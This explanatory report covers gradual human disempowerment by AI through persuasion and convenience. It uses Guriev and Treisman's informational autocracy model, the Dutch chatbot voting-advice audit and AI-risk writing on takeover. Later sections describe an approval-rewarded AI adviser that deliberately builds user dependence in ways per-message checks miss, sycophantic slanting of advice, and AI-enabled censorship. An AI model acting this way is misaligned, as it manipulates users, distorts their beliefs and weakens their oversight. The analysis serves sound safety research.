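# Gradual Disempowerment Through Persuasion and Convenience Rather Than Force

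## Losing influence without being forced

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, with no single moment of takeover. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the phrase for a future in which machines do most of the work and make most of the decisions that now depend on people. This can happen without violence. People may come to hold beliefs that someone else has shaped, or they may let a system decide for them because deciding is tiresome. Political scientists have studied a related loss under autocrats who stay in power by managing what citizens believe and jail relatively few of them.

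Chris Johnson, a 58-year-old from Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, had voted in every Georgia election for forty years. For much of that time, he read the local newspaper to work out which candidates shared his values. For the May 2026 primary, he asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which candidate was the most libertarian. It gave no direct answer until he told it to go by voting histories, and then it named Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, who was running for governor. "It felt easier, but I am not sure that everything was correct," Johnson said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026).

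Nobody threatened Johnson or kept the newspaper from him, and he still had his vote. But he now relied on a system to judge which candidate was closest to his views, and he had not checked the basis for its answer. If the answer was wrong and he followed it, his vote would support somebody else's politics.

Such answers can be badly wrong. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the national data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), one of the same two parties came out on top in over 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and with one chatbot in over 80%. The two were the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Several other parties hardly ever appeared, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly, as the University of Amsterdam (2025)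 noted. The authority suspected no plot: it stressed that the chatbots were not deliberately biased, The Jakarta Post (2025) reported. So a voter can lose some say without anyone having set out to take it. (The test covered the chatbots' answers and not anybody's actual vote, and the tools have improved since.)

Other voters seem to have gained influence by using chatbots. Robert Siebelink, a Californian choosing among 61 candidates for governor, filled in his ballot in under half an hour with Anthropic's assistant Claude and called it the most informed voting he had ever done. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one has to ask what the alternative is, since few voters will spend hours researching in a county office. Someone who would otherwise have guessed may well have more say after asking a chatbot.

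### Force, persuasion, manipulation and convenience

Force changes what people do by threatening them or physically removing their other options. Persuasion changes what they believe or want by giving them claims and reasons that they can examine and reject. Manipulation also changes beliefs or wants, but it bypasses the person's judgement, for instance with a fabricated fact, a hidden motive or an appeal timed for a moment of weakness. Philosophers dispute where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, but a workable test is whether the person would still be influenced if they saw how the influence worked. Convenience changes what people do by making one option less work than the rest, and it need not change their beliefs.

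Votes can be influenced by force, persuasion, manipulation or convenience. A thug at the polling station uses force. A candidate who hands out an honest leaflet uses persuasion, while one who puts an invented quotation in the leaflet uses manipulation. Sending voters a ballot that is already filled in and needs only a signature relies on convenience, and it may change more votes than the leaflets do.

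Convenience usually takes the form of delegation, or letting someone or something else decide, and most delegation is harmless. People hand over their tax returns and the choice of route to a strange address without losing anything they wanted to keep. This stays harmless as long as they can tell whether the job was done as they wished and take it back if it wasn't. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates fitted his values. He then checked the picks with friends who knew local politics better, and they agreed with his reasoning. Johnson either had no way to make a similar check or did not make one.

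A poor adviser to one voter affects only one vote, and the mistakes of many different advisers partly cancel out across an electorate. But when millions of people consult the same few AI systems, the systems' mistakes push their votes in the same direction.

### Beliefs, ability and leverage

"Influence" covers three things that a person can lose separately. The first is accurate beliefs about the world, including how well those in charge are doing. The second is the ability to judge and act without the system, for example by comparing candidates, writing a letter of complaint or noticing that an answer is wrong. The third is leverage, which people have when an institution needs something from them and therefore responds to them.

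Leverage, the least familiar of these, comes from institutions' dependence on human work and cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this implicit influence from the explicit ways in which people steer institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even tax collection depends mostly on voluntary compliance. Citizens have less influence when the state depends on them less. The standard example is the rentier state, which relies more on oil revenue or other outside income than on taxes and can therefore be less attentive to its population. Its citizens may understand how they are governed and be capable of running things better, but still lack the leverage to change anything.

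Persuasion and manipulation change people's beliefs. Convenience first weakens their ability to manage without the system, because skills fade without use and alternatives such as the local newspaper may close for lack of readers. It then affects their beliefs too, since a person who has stopped checking the system's answers will absorb its errors. Replacement by machines reduces people's leverage. An employer who can run the plant without its workers doesn't need to deceive them or make them lazy, because a strike would no longer stop production. Johnson still had his leverage, which was his vote. The chatbot put at risk the accuracy of one belief and, if the habit lasts, a skill he had practised for decades.

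### Two bodies of work

Economist Sergei Guriev and political scientist Daniel Treisman use the term informational autocracy, also called spin dictatorship, for a regime whose ruler survives mainly by convincing the public that he is competent, with little open violence. The greatest threat to such a ruler is the informed elite, the minority who can see how well he really performs and could tell everyone else. Guriev and Treisman's formal model sets out when he will censor these people and when he will buy their silence. Citizens under him mainly lose accurate beliefs. He works to shape those beliefs because citizens still have leverage and could vote him out or protest in large numbers if they knew the truth.

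The second is writing on AI risk, which for a long time concentrated on sudden takeover, in which a system far more capable than any human escapes control and seizes power before anyone can respond. A smaller body of work has asked whether people might instead lose control gradually. Like the political scientists, it is interested in power without open violence, but in its worst case people lose their leverage, so nobody has to keep them contented or deceived. This could happen without a ruler, through companies and governments each doing what benefits it.

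The idea of a slow ending for humanity is older than present-day chatbots. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a relatively sudden disaster. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises but evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until little or nothing of what people value remains. Bostrom was thinking of evolutionary competition over very long periods, not propaganda. His closest example to rule by managed belief is a world government protected from revolt by surveillance or mind-control technology. He classed this as a crunch, in which life goes on but human potential is permanently thwarted. He also wrote that choices made soon may determine whether a whimper can be stopped at all, a point later writers took up.

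*What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), suggests that people could lose influence without being forced because machine learning improves faster at tasks whose results are easy to measure. It searches through enormous numbers of strategies for those that score well. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, but there is no quick way to measure whether Bob has been helped to find out if he *should* vote for her. Similarly, it is easier to measure whether someone feels less uncertain than whether they know more, which is a reason for caution about voters who report feeling well informed. Christiano expected the measurable results to stop tracking what people care about, so that a police force, for example, creates a sense of security by hiding its failures. There might be no point at which everyone agreed that things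 had gone wrong.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments under Christiano's post that this account obscures the outcome, in which AI systems control the means of coercion whatever the route. He said readers were coming away with the idea that no robot armies were involved. Christiano largely agreed about the end state and guessed that a takeover might follow within a year or so after things went badly wrong. He focused on the earlier period because it held the last chances to change course. Shulman doubted that this middle stage would last at all, because people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose the rest of their power. If he is right, disempowerment without force is a temporary stage, and evidence about persuasion or convenience helps explain how disempowerment begins.

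Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions, such as manipulation and misinformation, weaken institutions and trust over time until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of influence that needs no trigger. In their account, human influence can shrink even while the economy grows and public services improve, because machines have become the more competitive choice in nearly every role. General catalogues of AI risk now include gradual loss of control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists it separately from sudden loss of control. Of the two, leading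 AI companies typically test their models only for the sudden kind.

### How an assistant is trained and steered

A conversational AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a neural network that a developer trains to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that rate well. Habits such as declining to pick a candidate come largely from this second stage. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, also comes partly from this stage, because raters like agreement. Whoever offers the assistant to the public can also add written instructions to the start of every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Rewriting these instructions takes minutes and can change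 the answers every user gets.

An assistant's controllers are the companies or governments that decide on its training, instructions and deployment. A government can also pressure a company. Anthropic, for example, has said that users who ask about politics should get balanced answers that help them reach their own conclusions. Other people can influence an assistant's answers too. Users do it through their wording, as Johnson did when he rephrased his question and got the name he hadn't got the first time. Many assistants search the web before answering, so anyone who publishes online can also influence what they say. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that campaign strategists have begun posting more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points.

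### Reading the evidence

Most experiments on persuasion report a persuasive effect, which is the difference in opinion or behaviour, in percentage points, between people who received a message and a comparison group who did not. If 44% of people who talked to a chatbot then support a policy, against 40% of the comparison group, the effect is 4 points. This is a net figure, so it could mean that four people in a hundred were won over, or that ten were won over while six others were put off. If only a quarter of the electorate has such a conversation, the effect on the whole electorate is about 1 point, and in a two-candidate race a shift of 1 point from one side to the other changes the margin by 2. Some studies instead measure each person's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. A 4-point effect then means that average agreement rose by 4 points, possibly without anyone changing sides.

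Comparisons of regimes cover whole countries over decades, which no experiment can, but countries differ in so many ways that causes are hard to identify. Experiments on censorship avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen people access to blocked or independent news. They can show what those people then read and believe, but not what would happen if the entire country gained access at once. Experiments on AI persuasion are good at isolating a change in belief, but their participants have usually agreed to sit through a conversation that people outside a study could leave.

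Studies of lost ability are useful when they take the tool away and see how people manage without it. Most of these studies are short, but a politically important loss might take years. Logs of real conversations show what people ask assistants and how far they defer to them, but they normally end with the conversation, so they don't show what the user did next, and they have no comparison group. Auditors put chosen questions to a model, as the Dutch authority did. This can reveal a slant without showing who, if anyone, introduced it, and a single set of questions may mislead because answers differ from user to user. Researchers tracking AI answers about elections in the United States told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections*, that it was too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias.

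The evidence is thinnest for the claim that citizens lose leverage when a state needs them less. Researchers cannot randomly assign states to depend less on their citizens, so the argument relies on history, especially that of rentier states, and on the assumption that income from machines would affect a government much as income from oil has.

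## How a ruler can survive by managing beliefs: the formal model

Guriev and Treisman's theory of informational autocracy is a mathematical game in which each player does what is best for him given what he expects the others to do. The game and its notation come from their *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015). *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020) uses the same players and tools to explain why some countries get this kind of regime while others get a violent dictatorship or a democracy.

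### What citizens see

The ruler is either competent (θ = 1) or incompetent (θ = 0). Competence means the ability to promote economic growth, or at least not to wreck the economy, and to defend the country. The ruler and an informed elite both know whether he is competent, but the elite is too small to overthrow him alone. The general public could overthrow him but doesn't know whether he is competent. It initially believes that he is with probability θ̄, which is also the probability that a replacement would be competent.

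Citizens judge the ruler's competence from three signals. They see their own living standards, C, which include public services. They receive state propaganda, which always presents the ruler as competent, and find it either convincing (p = 1) or unconvincing (p = 0). They may also hear from the informed elite, through independent media, that he is incompetent (z = 0), or hear no such message (z = 1). They do not see national income, Y, which is either high or low. Income is more likely to be high under a competent ruler, but it also depends on luck, so low income alone does not prove that he is incompetent.

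Citizens revolt when their belief that the ruler is competent falls below θ̄ − K, where K is the cost to them of changing the regime. Guriev and Treisman assume that the elite can hide a ruler's incompetence but cannot convincingly accuse a competent ruler of it. They also assume that a competent ruler can always make his propaganda convincing, at no cost. So a warning from the elite that reaches citizens, or unconvincing propaganda, proves the ruler incompetent, and citizens revolt. If the propaganda convinces them and they hear no warning, they judge him by their living standards and revolt only if these are below a threshold, C*.

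Citizens reason correctly when they give some weight to convincing propaganda, even though the ruler has an obvious motive to lie. An incompetent ruler has to pay to fake what a competent one can show for free, and sometimes he can't pay enough. A convincing broadcast is therefore some evidence that the ruler is competent.

### Where the money goes

The ruler's budget is Y = C + P + X + R. He spends P on propaganda, X on censorship and R on rewards for members of the elite who keep quiet, and citizens live on the remainder, C. Police come in later, as an extension of the model. Propaganda covers anything that makes him seem more competent, including a quarrel with a foreign power that he can blame for a stagnant economy. The categories overlap in practice. Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru paid the main television channels more than $36 million a year to skew their coverage. Guriev and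 Treisman list this under censorship, but it also bought off people who could have criticised him.

A competent ruler spends nothing on any of this and leaves all of Y to his citizens. An incompetent ruler can survive only by passing for a competent one who has had bad luck. He can do this only in a good year, when he gives citizens just what they would have had under a competent ruler in a bad year and spends the difference, ΔY, on managing what they believe. Citizens see low living standards and hear a convincing excuse but no warning, so they cannot tell whether their ruler is incompetent or unlucky. In a bad year, an incompetent ruler has nothing left over for manipulation, and citizens overthrow him.

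His chance of getting both good signals in a good year is

[1 − (1 − x)(N − n)/N] × P/P̂

The ruler has bought n of the N groups that make up the elite, and he blocks a share x of the warnings from the rest. P̂ is what he would have to spend for his propaganda to be certain to convince the public. The part in square brackets is the chance that no warning reaches the public, and P/P̂ is the chance that the propaganda convinces. The model multiplies these chances because he needs both things to happen. Silencing critics is worth more to him when his propaganda is more convincing, and vice versa, so propaganda complements both censorship and co-optation. Censorship and co-optation are substitutes, because a ruler who has bought every critic has nobody left to censor.

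### Buying critics or blocking them

An elite group that keeps quiet gives up a chance of getting a better ruler, so it wants payment for its silence. Its price depends on how much better off it would be under a new ruler and how much its warning would add to the chance of a revolt. Many small groups are cheaper to buy than a few large ones, because each small group knows that its own warning would matter little. The price also rises when propaganda becomes cheaper. More citizens would then believe the ruler unless warned, so a warning does more to change the outcome, and the higher price of silence pushes the ruler towards censorship.

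The game can settle into either of two stable patterns. In one, the ruler buys the entire elite and spends the rest on propaganda. In the other, the entire elite joins the opposition, and he splits his manipulation budget equally between propaganda and censorship. His chances of getting through a good year are then

- ΔY / [P̂(1 + a)] with co-optation, and
- ΔY² / (4P̂X̂) with censorship,

where a is the cost of buying the elite relative to the cost of propaganda, and X̂ is the cost of blocking every warning when the whole elite is in opposition. Guriev and Treisman plot one case with P̂ and X̂ both at 1 and a at 2.5. If ΔY is 0.5, the formulas give him a 14% chance with co-optation and 6% with censorship.

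A ruler always does better with co-optation when both patterns are possible, but he can still get stuck with censorship. The payment each group would accept depends on what it expects the other groups to do, and he cannot win them all over by offering a little money. Guriev and Treisman suggest that this is why otherwise similar dictatorships behave so differently. In 2013, Iran had the world's strictest limits on internet content, while Morocco had some of the loosest and relied on patronage. This contrast fits the theory, but the countries differ in many other ways.

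Which tools are substitutes and which are complements depends on assumptions that Guriev and Treisman also relax. If some members of the elite are too principled to take bribes, the ruler has to censor them and bribe the rest. Censorship and co-optation then complement each other, because bribing some critics is useless if the others can still be heard. If signals sometimes reach citizens garbled, citizens may overlook one bad signal when the other is good. A ruler who needs only one good signal can use propaganda in place of censorship.

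### What citizens can infer from silence

Citizens who hear no criticism have to work out whether there was none or the ruler blocked it. This report's own example uses invented numbers and omits propaganda, bribes and living standards. The ruler is either competent or incompetent. Citizens start with a belief of 0.5 that he is competent, and they revolt if that belief falls below 0.5. Critics issue a warning with probability 0.9 if he is incompetent and, by mistake, with probability 0.1 if he is competent. Only an incompetent ruler censors, as in Guriev and Treisman's model.

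Without censorship, an incompetent ruler survives only when the critics stay silent, which is 10% of the time. If he blocks a share x of warnings, citizens hear nothing with probability 0.1 + 0.9x. Under a competent ruler, they hear nothing with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, citizens who hear nothing believe the ruler is competent with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9x).

| Share of warnings blocked | Belief after silence, allowing for censorship | Incompetent ruler survives | Belief after silence, ignoring censorship | Incompetent ruler survives |
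|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.90 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.62 | 55% | 0.90 | 55% |
| 80% | 0.52 | 82% | 0.90 | 82% |
| 100% | 0.47 | 0% | 0.90 | 100% |

At 80% blocking, citizens who fully allow for censorship still treat silence as very slight evidence that the ruler is competent, and the ruler survives 82% of the time. They reason correctly, yet most of the time they keep a ruler they would have removed if they had known the truth. Their reasoning protects them only when blocking exceeds about 89%. They would then hear fewer warnings under an incompetent ruler than under a competent one with a free press, so silence becomes a reason to revolt. After silence, a citizen who ignores censorship puts the probability that the ruler is competent at 0.9 however much the ruler blocks, so total censorship works on such citizens.

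The careful citizens in the example need to know roughly how much the ruler blocks. If they expect him to block 80% and he secretly blocks everything, they will go on believing him. Guriev and Treisman prevent this in their model by assuming that he can't afford to block every warning. This safeguard would be weaker if censorship were cheap and hard to notice.

### How a bad ruler gains a good reputation

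When a ruler survives the year, citizens have seen low living standards, convincing propaganda and no warnings. A competent ruler produces this combination whenever he has bad luck, but an incompetent one produces it only if he has good luck and his manipulation works. If an incompetent ruler is less likely to produce it than a competent one, citizens are right to think better of the ruler who is still in office.

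Suppose a competent ruler has a bad year 30% of the time, an incompetent one has a good year 40% of the time, and manipulation then works 14% of the time, as in the co-optation case above. An incompetent ruler has a less than 6% chance of getting through, while a competent ruler has a 30% chance of looking the same. Citizens who began with a 0.5 probability that the ruler is competent should now raise it to about 0.84. They are wrong in this case, because this ruler is one of the few incompetent ones to have got this far.

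In this basic version, living standards stay at the same low level each year. Guriev and Treisman also solve a version in which national income can take any value within a range. There, a ruler with a better reputation can give citizens less and still stay in power, so if he keeps surviving, his reputation rises while living standards fall.

A ruler can also be too good at manipulation. If an incompetent ruler's manipulation succeeds more often than a competent ruler has bad luck, citizens discount the good signals and think less of their ruler every year. Eventually they revolt even when the propaganda is convincing and they have received no warnings.

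### Why open violence gives the ruler away

A competent ruler doesn't need violence to silence critics, so citizens who see it can conclude that theirs is incompetent. This makes violence risky, even though it would seem cheaper than paying critics to stay silent. In 2000, a tape that appeared to implicate Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, in the killing of a journalist set off protests that led to the Orange Revolution four years later. The security services' murder of a popular priest, Jerzy Popieluszko, had a similar effect in Poland in the 1980s, according to Guriev and Treisman's *Informational Autocrats* (2018).

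When an aide suggested threatening to kill the owner of a television business, Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, refused. He pointed to the trouble that Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet had run into and said, "We will not be so clumsy." The government instead took away the owner's Peruvian citizenship, and he lost the business under rules against foreign ownership of media.

Guriev and Treisman examine repression of the public and of the elite separately. Spending on riot police raises K, the cost of revolt, so citizens will put up with a worse ruler. But it also takes money from propaganda, bribes and censorship, so it lowers the ruler's chances of survival when those would be enough to keep him in power. When they would fail, he buys just enough repression to make them work again. Threats against the elite save him money on bribes, but the public may notice them. He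 makes no threats if the public is very likely to notice, but if secrecy is easier, he mixes threats with rewards or uses threats alone. An informational autocrat in this model may therefore use violence if he can hide it. This helps explain why rulers who have opponents murdered often deny it, even though admitting it would frighten more people.

Fear also hurts a ruler by stopping people from telling him what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this the dictator's dilemma, and *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) formalises it. In a sufficiently repressive regime, neither the ruler nor the opposition clearly knows how popular the ruler is.

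### When manipulation fails

Economic shocks can end the strategy in two ways. A severe downturn leaves an incompetent ruler unable to pay for both tolerable living standards and manipulation. Large swings between good and bad years also make people suspicious of good signals, because they know that a lucky incompetent ruler could easily have paid for them. Guriev and Treisman extend this argument to comparisons with other countries. If similar countries are doing much better, citizens may infer that their own ruler is spending the difference on himself and his image.

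A ruler can survive some downturns. The model with a range of incomes implies that a ruler who relies on censorship will spend a larger share of income on propaganda and censorship as the economy worsens. Turkey's growth fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2012, and over roughly the same period the number of journalists in jail rose from 4 to 49. Guriev and Treisman describe this as consistent with their prediction, and evidence from one country over two years can't show more than that. Jailing 49 journalists is also fairly visible, which fits poorly with a theory in which the government hides its repression.

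A large informed elite is the other main threat. As education and access to information spread, the ruler has more people to bribe and probably more messages to censor. In the 2020 article, Guriev and Treisman find that informational autocracies prevail over violent dictatorships once the informed elite is large enough, but that democracies replace informational autocracies when the elite is too large to bribe or censor. In poor countries with a small elite, repression is more cost-effective.

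At middle levels of development, both informational autocracy and democracy are possible, and Guriev and Treisman argue that which one results depends on how attentive the public is to political messages. A 2019 Cato Institute research brief on their work instead attributes the outcome to the state's advantage over independent media in reaching the public. These factors can vary separately, because people who pay little attention to politics may still get what news they have from independent sources. People who follow politics closely may hear only the state's side, in which case their attention doesn't help them.

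### Whether citizens reason this well

In Guriev and Treisman's model, citizens know how much propaganda and censorship cost, work out how an incompetent ruler would spend his money, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. No actual public does this, but the assumption shows that manipulation can work even on people who aren't stupid or brainwashed. However, some of the model's results depend heavily on this assumption. For instance, when propaganda becomes more expensive, the ruler spends more on manipulation, because citizens know that faking is harder and so trust a convincing message more. Guriev and Treisman point out that an analysis that ignored these inferences would predict the opposite.

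*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) starts from the other extreme. Each citizen receives a private signal equal to the true state of affairs plus the regime's propaganda, minus the opposition's counter-propaganda, plus random noise. Citizens treat the signal as if it contained only the truth and the noise, so even modest propaganda shifts what they believe. The paper's justification is that people are often overwhelmed by conflicting stories. To correct for the slant, they would need to know how each side chooses its messages, which depends on how everyone else will respond.

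Real citizens probably fall somewhere between the two. Many people know that state television is slanted but don't know by how much. In the worked example, a citizen who allows for only half of the actual censorship would never become suspicious. He would mistake total blocking for 50% blocking and put the chance that the ruler is competent at 0.62. Suspicion therefore limits a censor only if people know roughly how much they are missing.

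### Whether citizens could revolt

In the model, citizens overthrow the ruler if they conclude that he is incompetent. Guriev and Treisman leave out the problem of coordination, which is how people who want him gone find out that enough others will join them. In practice, a ruler can survive even when nearly everyone knows he is incompetent, if nobody knows how many others know it.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that the first people to protest give everyone else information about how widespread discontent is and how dangerous it is to show it. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann modelled this process and drew on five cycles of protests in Leipzig in 1989–91 to argue that it helps explain the fall of communism in East Germany. A ruler whose public learns this way would gain more from preventing a visible crowd than from suppressing criticism of his record.

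Autocrats fall to coups more often than to mass uprisings, but Guriev and Treisman say the model can describe a coup too, with the top generals and ministers as the informed and the officers and soldiers as the uninformed. The generals know what the ruler is like but need to convince the soldiers. Guriev and Treisman add that coups tend to happen when a ruler is unpopular and already facing unrest, so the wider public's beliefs still matter.

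If revolt became impossible, or so harmful to citizens that no replacement was worth it, the ruler would have no reason to manage beliefs. Guriev and Treisman rule this out by assuming that repression is expensive. If the ruler could cheaply make revolt that harmful, they write, he would always do so and never use his other tools. Their theory is therefore of little use for understanding citizens who have lost their leverage.

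### Propaganda as a show of strength

Much state propaganda is too dull or implausible to seem likely to convince anybody, but the political scientist Haifeng Huang has argued that it can work without doing so. In Huang's model, citizens respond to how much propaganda there is, whatever its content. A government that can fill every channel and classroom with its messages can probably also crush a rebellion, so even people who find the messages ridiculous are less inclined to resist. Huang (2018) notes that Chinese citizens often dislike and mock the state's flagship television news. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog essay on Huang's work, gives Trajan's Column in Rome as an ancient parallel. People on the ground can't make out most of its carvings, but they can see that the emperor was able to put it up.

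Huang tested the idea on students at a Chinese university who had to take courses in political education. Only 8% said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government than the rest, but they were less willing to take part in dissent and more likely to think the government was strong. *Study*, a summary from Huang's university, UC Merced, reports that the courses generally failed to persuade students but left them believing in the government's capacity for social control.

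The blog essay raises the possibility that able students both remember more and judge the government's strength more accurately, in which case the courses may have had no effect. A commenter, "HF", replies that the study compared students with similar academic standing, whose attention to the lectures varied for incidental reasons. That deals with general ability, but attention was not randomly assigned. A cautious student might both memorise the official line and avoid protests. The result is suggestive, and it comes from students at one university.

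In Guriev and Treisman's notation, persuasive propaganda raises citizens' estimate of θ, the ruler's competence, while intimidating propaganda raises K, the expected cost of a revolt. A government can do both, but a story planted in a seemingly independent newspaper works best if readers don't know who is behind it, while a show of strength requires that everyone knows. Surveys that find people sceptical of state media are therefore evidence against persuasion but reveal little about intimidation, and a low rate of protest is compatible with either.

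## Four ways AI could erode human influence without force

AI could erode people's influence without force in four main ways, which differ in who, if anyone, directs the process. A government or company could use AI to manage what people believe. An AI system could pursue its own aims through the advice it gives. An assistant could slant its advice towards what users like to hear because its developer trained it to please them. Or companies, governments and individuals could each hand work to machines for sensible reasons, without anyone directing the overall change, until institutions no longer needed people.

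### A controller manages beliefs

A controller who wants to manage beliefs has to control the systems people use, either by owning them or by getting their developers to comply. It then has to get its messages to people, who must be paying attention. People must also fail to notice how much they are missing, which depends on few of them checking a source outside its control. Guriev and Treisman's informational autocrat has the same tasks, so their model helps show which of his costs AI would reduce.

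Propaganda becomes far cheaper to produce. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan, a Stanford professor who studies political communication in China, tells Truex that she expects AI to reduce the cost of producing information to zero. Censorship may become easier too. Molly Roberts of the University of California San Diego, whom Truex also interviewed, compares the few leading AI models to television before cable, when a small number of channels supplied most people's information and were easy to co-opt. A government can block foreign assistants and regulate the domestic ones that most people will then use. Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that powerful AI systems now enable Chinese censorship in private as well as in public.

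Watching critics used to require many people. Roberts points out that governments had to recruit, train and monitor the watchers, who could have motives of their own. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. The informed elite could shrink as well. A ruler has to buy or silence economists, editors and senior officials partly because he needs their work, and AI might do that work instead. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, unlike human officials, do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, as long as somebody controls them.

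Guriev and Treisman's formulas give a rough idea of how much this could help a ruler. In the case they plot, an incompetent ruler stays in power through a good year 14% of the time if he buys the elite and 6% of the time if he censors it. If AI halved the cost of propaganda and censorship but not of buying the elite, his chances would rise to about 17% if he buys the elite and 25% if he censors it. Cheap AI would therefore make censoring the elite more attractive than buying it.

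Elected politicians have some of the same incentives. *Polarization by Design* (2025) notes that democratic leaders need enough citizens to back a policy, so they must either accept existing opinions or spend money changing them. School curricula, public broadcasting and propaganda campaigns were slow and imprecise ways to change opinions. If AI makes persuasion cheap and precise, elites can design the distribution of opinion in their country.

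Persuasion remains difficult in other ways. Machines can produce more text, but people's attention is still limited, so Pan doubts that persuasion measured in experiments will carry over to elections in which every party uses the same tools. The ruler still has to provide tolerable living standards. He may also lose credibility, because citizens who know that a convincing message costs almost nothing to fake have less reason to believe one. Pan mentions a theoretical paper on how political interests capture media, in which fully rational readers simply learn less.

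Automated censorship can also undermine itself. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues, in Roberts's summary, that a system needs examples of forbidden speech to recognise it, and people who censor themselves don't supply any. The system may then fail in a crisis, when people suddenly say things unlike its examples. Surveillance errors can also backfire. Truex imagines a population in which one person in a hundred is a dissident and the system wrongly flags another five to ten, giving those people a new grievance. Greater accuracy would reduce the backlash, as Roberts says, and so would confining the errors to a small group. Pan says the Chinese protests of 2022 happened because the zero-Covid lockdowns disrupted daily life for a large share of the population.

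### An adviser with aims of its own

An AI system could also gain influence for itself. For this to happen, its training would have to leave it with an aim that its users don't share, and it would have to act on that aim consistently, since unrelated slants in millions of conversations would mostly cancel out. People would also have to follow its advice often enough to matter, and the pattern would have to go unnoticed until it was too late to correct.

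An older tradition in AI safety held that a system that can only answer questions is fairly safe, because people are free to ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how this freedom can shrink with use. The central quantity is ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. With probability ε the person does what the adviser recommends, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. After each exchange, reliance changes to

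(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades without encouragement, and η is how strongly a message builds it. A flattering or dependence-building message has a high η. In Oberman's example, a person asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone, even though the destination hasn't changed.

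Oberman then asks when an adviser rewarded for approval would build reliance on purpose. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more dependent. The second choice loses it some approval now, but a user who defers more will second-guess it less and rate later answers higher. Whether this raises the adviser's total reward depends on how much future approval counts. In the worked example, a dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 units and closes 1% of the remaining gap to total reliance, and each round counts for 95% as much as the one before. If reliance never fades, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser maximizes its reward by building reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows about 47% of its advice, and giving the most helpful answers after that.

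If the adviser's memory is wiped every 15 rounds, building the user's reliance is never worthwhile for the adviser, and its best policy is to answer helpfully throughout. If the wipe comes every 16 rounds, building some reliance becomes worthwhile. A safety check at launch would not distinguish the two cases, because the system is the same in both. Checking messages one at a time would also miss the danger, since a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the user was already going to do. A fixed limit on reliance caps how much more control the user can lose, but neither the limit nor the memory wipe reverses the changes that earlier advice has already caused.

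This adviser has no political programme and does not want power. It encourages people to rely on it because that raises its ratings, but a system with a political programme could use the same reliance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise argues that one AI system's rational strategy would lead to a world in which people keep formal authority but lose effective influence, even without competition between systems.

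The model leaves out much of what makes good advice useful. Its users can only obey or ignore the adviser, whereas a real driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. Oberman acknowledges this. The model's users also have no rival adviser to consult, and its numbers illustrate what could happen without estimating how real users behave. On the other hand, the model also excludes losses from changes in what the person wants and from the decay of skills they no longer use.

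### An assistant that pleases

Advice can become politically slanted without anyone seeking political influence. A developer rewards an assistant for answers that users like. The assistant picks up cues about a user's politics and adjusts its answers to match, and the user treats those answers as information. This requires that pleasing answers differ from accurate ones, that the assistant can tell what would please the user, and that users don't fully correct for the slant.

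*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, models this situation. In the model, the AI has more information than the user about a fact that affects which choice is best. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it has an incentive to slant its message towards what the user would like to believe.

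Sophisticated users anticipate the shading and correct for it. They still learn less than they would from a plain answer, because the AI's messages vary less with the facts and users can't recover the missing information. Users who underestimate the AI's motive mistake its accommodation of their politics for evidence. Their preferences then influence their factual beliefs, which leads to polarisation and radicalisation in the model. Greater sophistication helps people interpret the messages, but it can also make the messages themselves worse. Users who already know more get more informative and less slanted advice, so the people who most need help get the worst advice.

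In the model, distortion matters most when a person's wishes conflict with their beliefs. A voter who wants a tax cut but suspects that the country can't afford it is more at risk than one who wants it and thinks the country can afford it. This differs from the usual picture of an echo chamber, in which people with firm and consistent views are most at risk.

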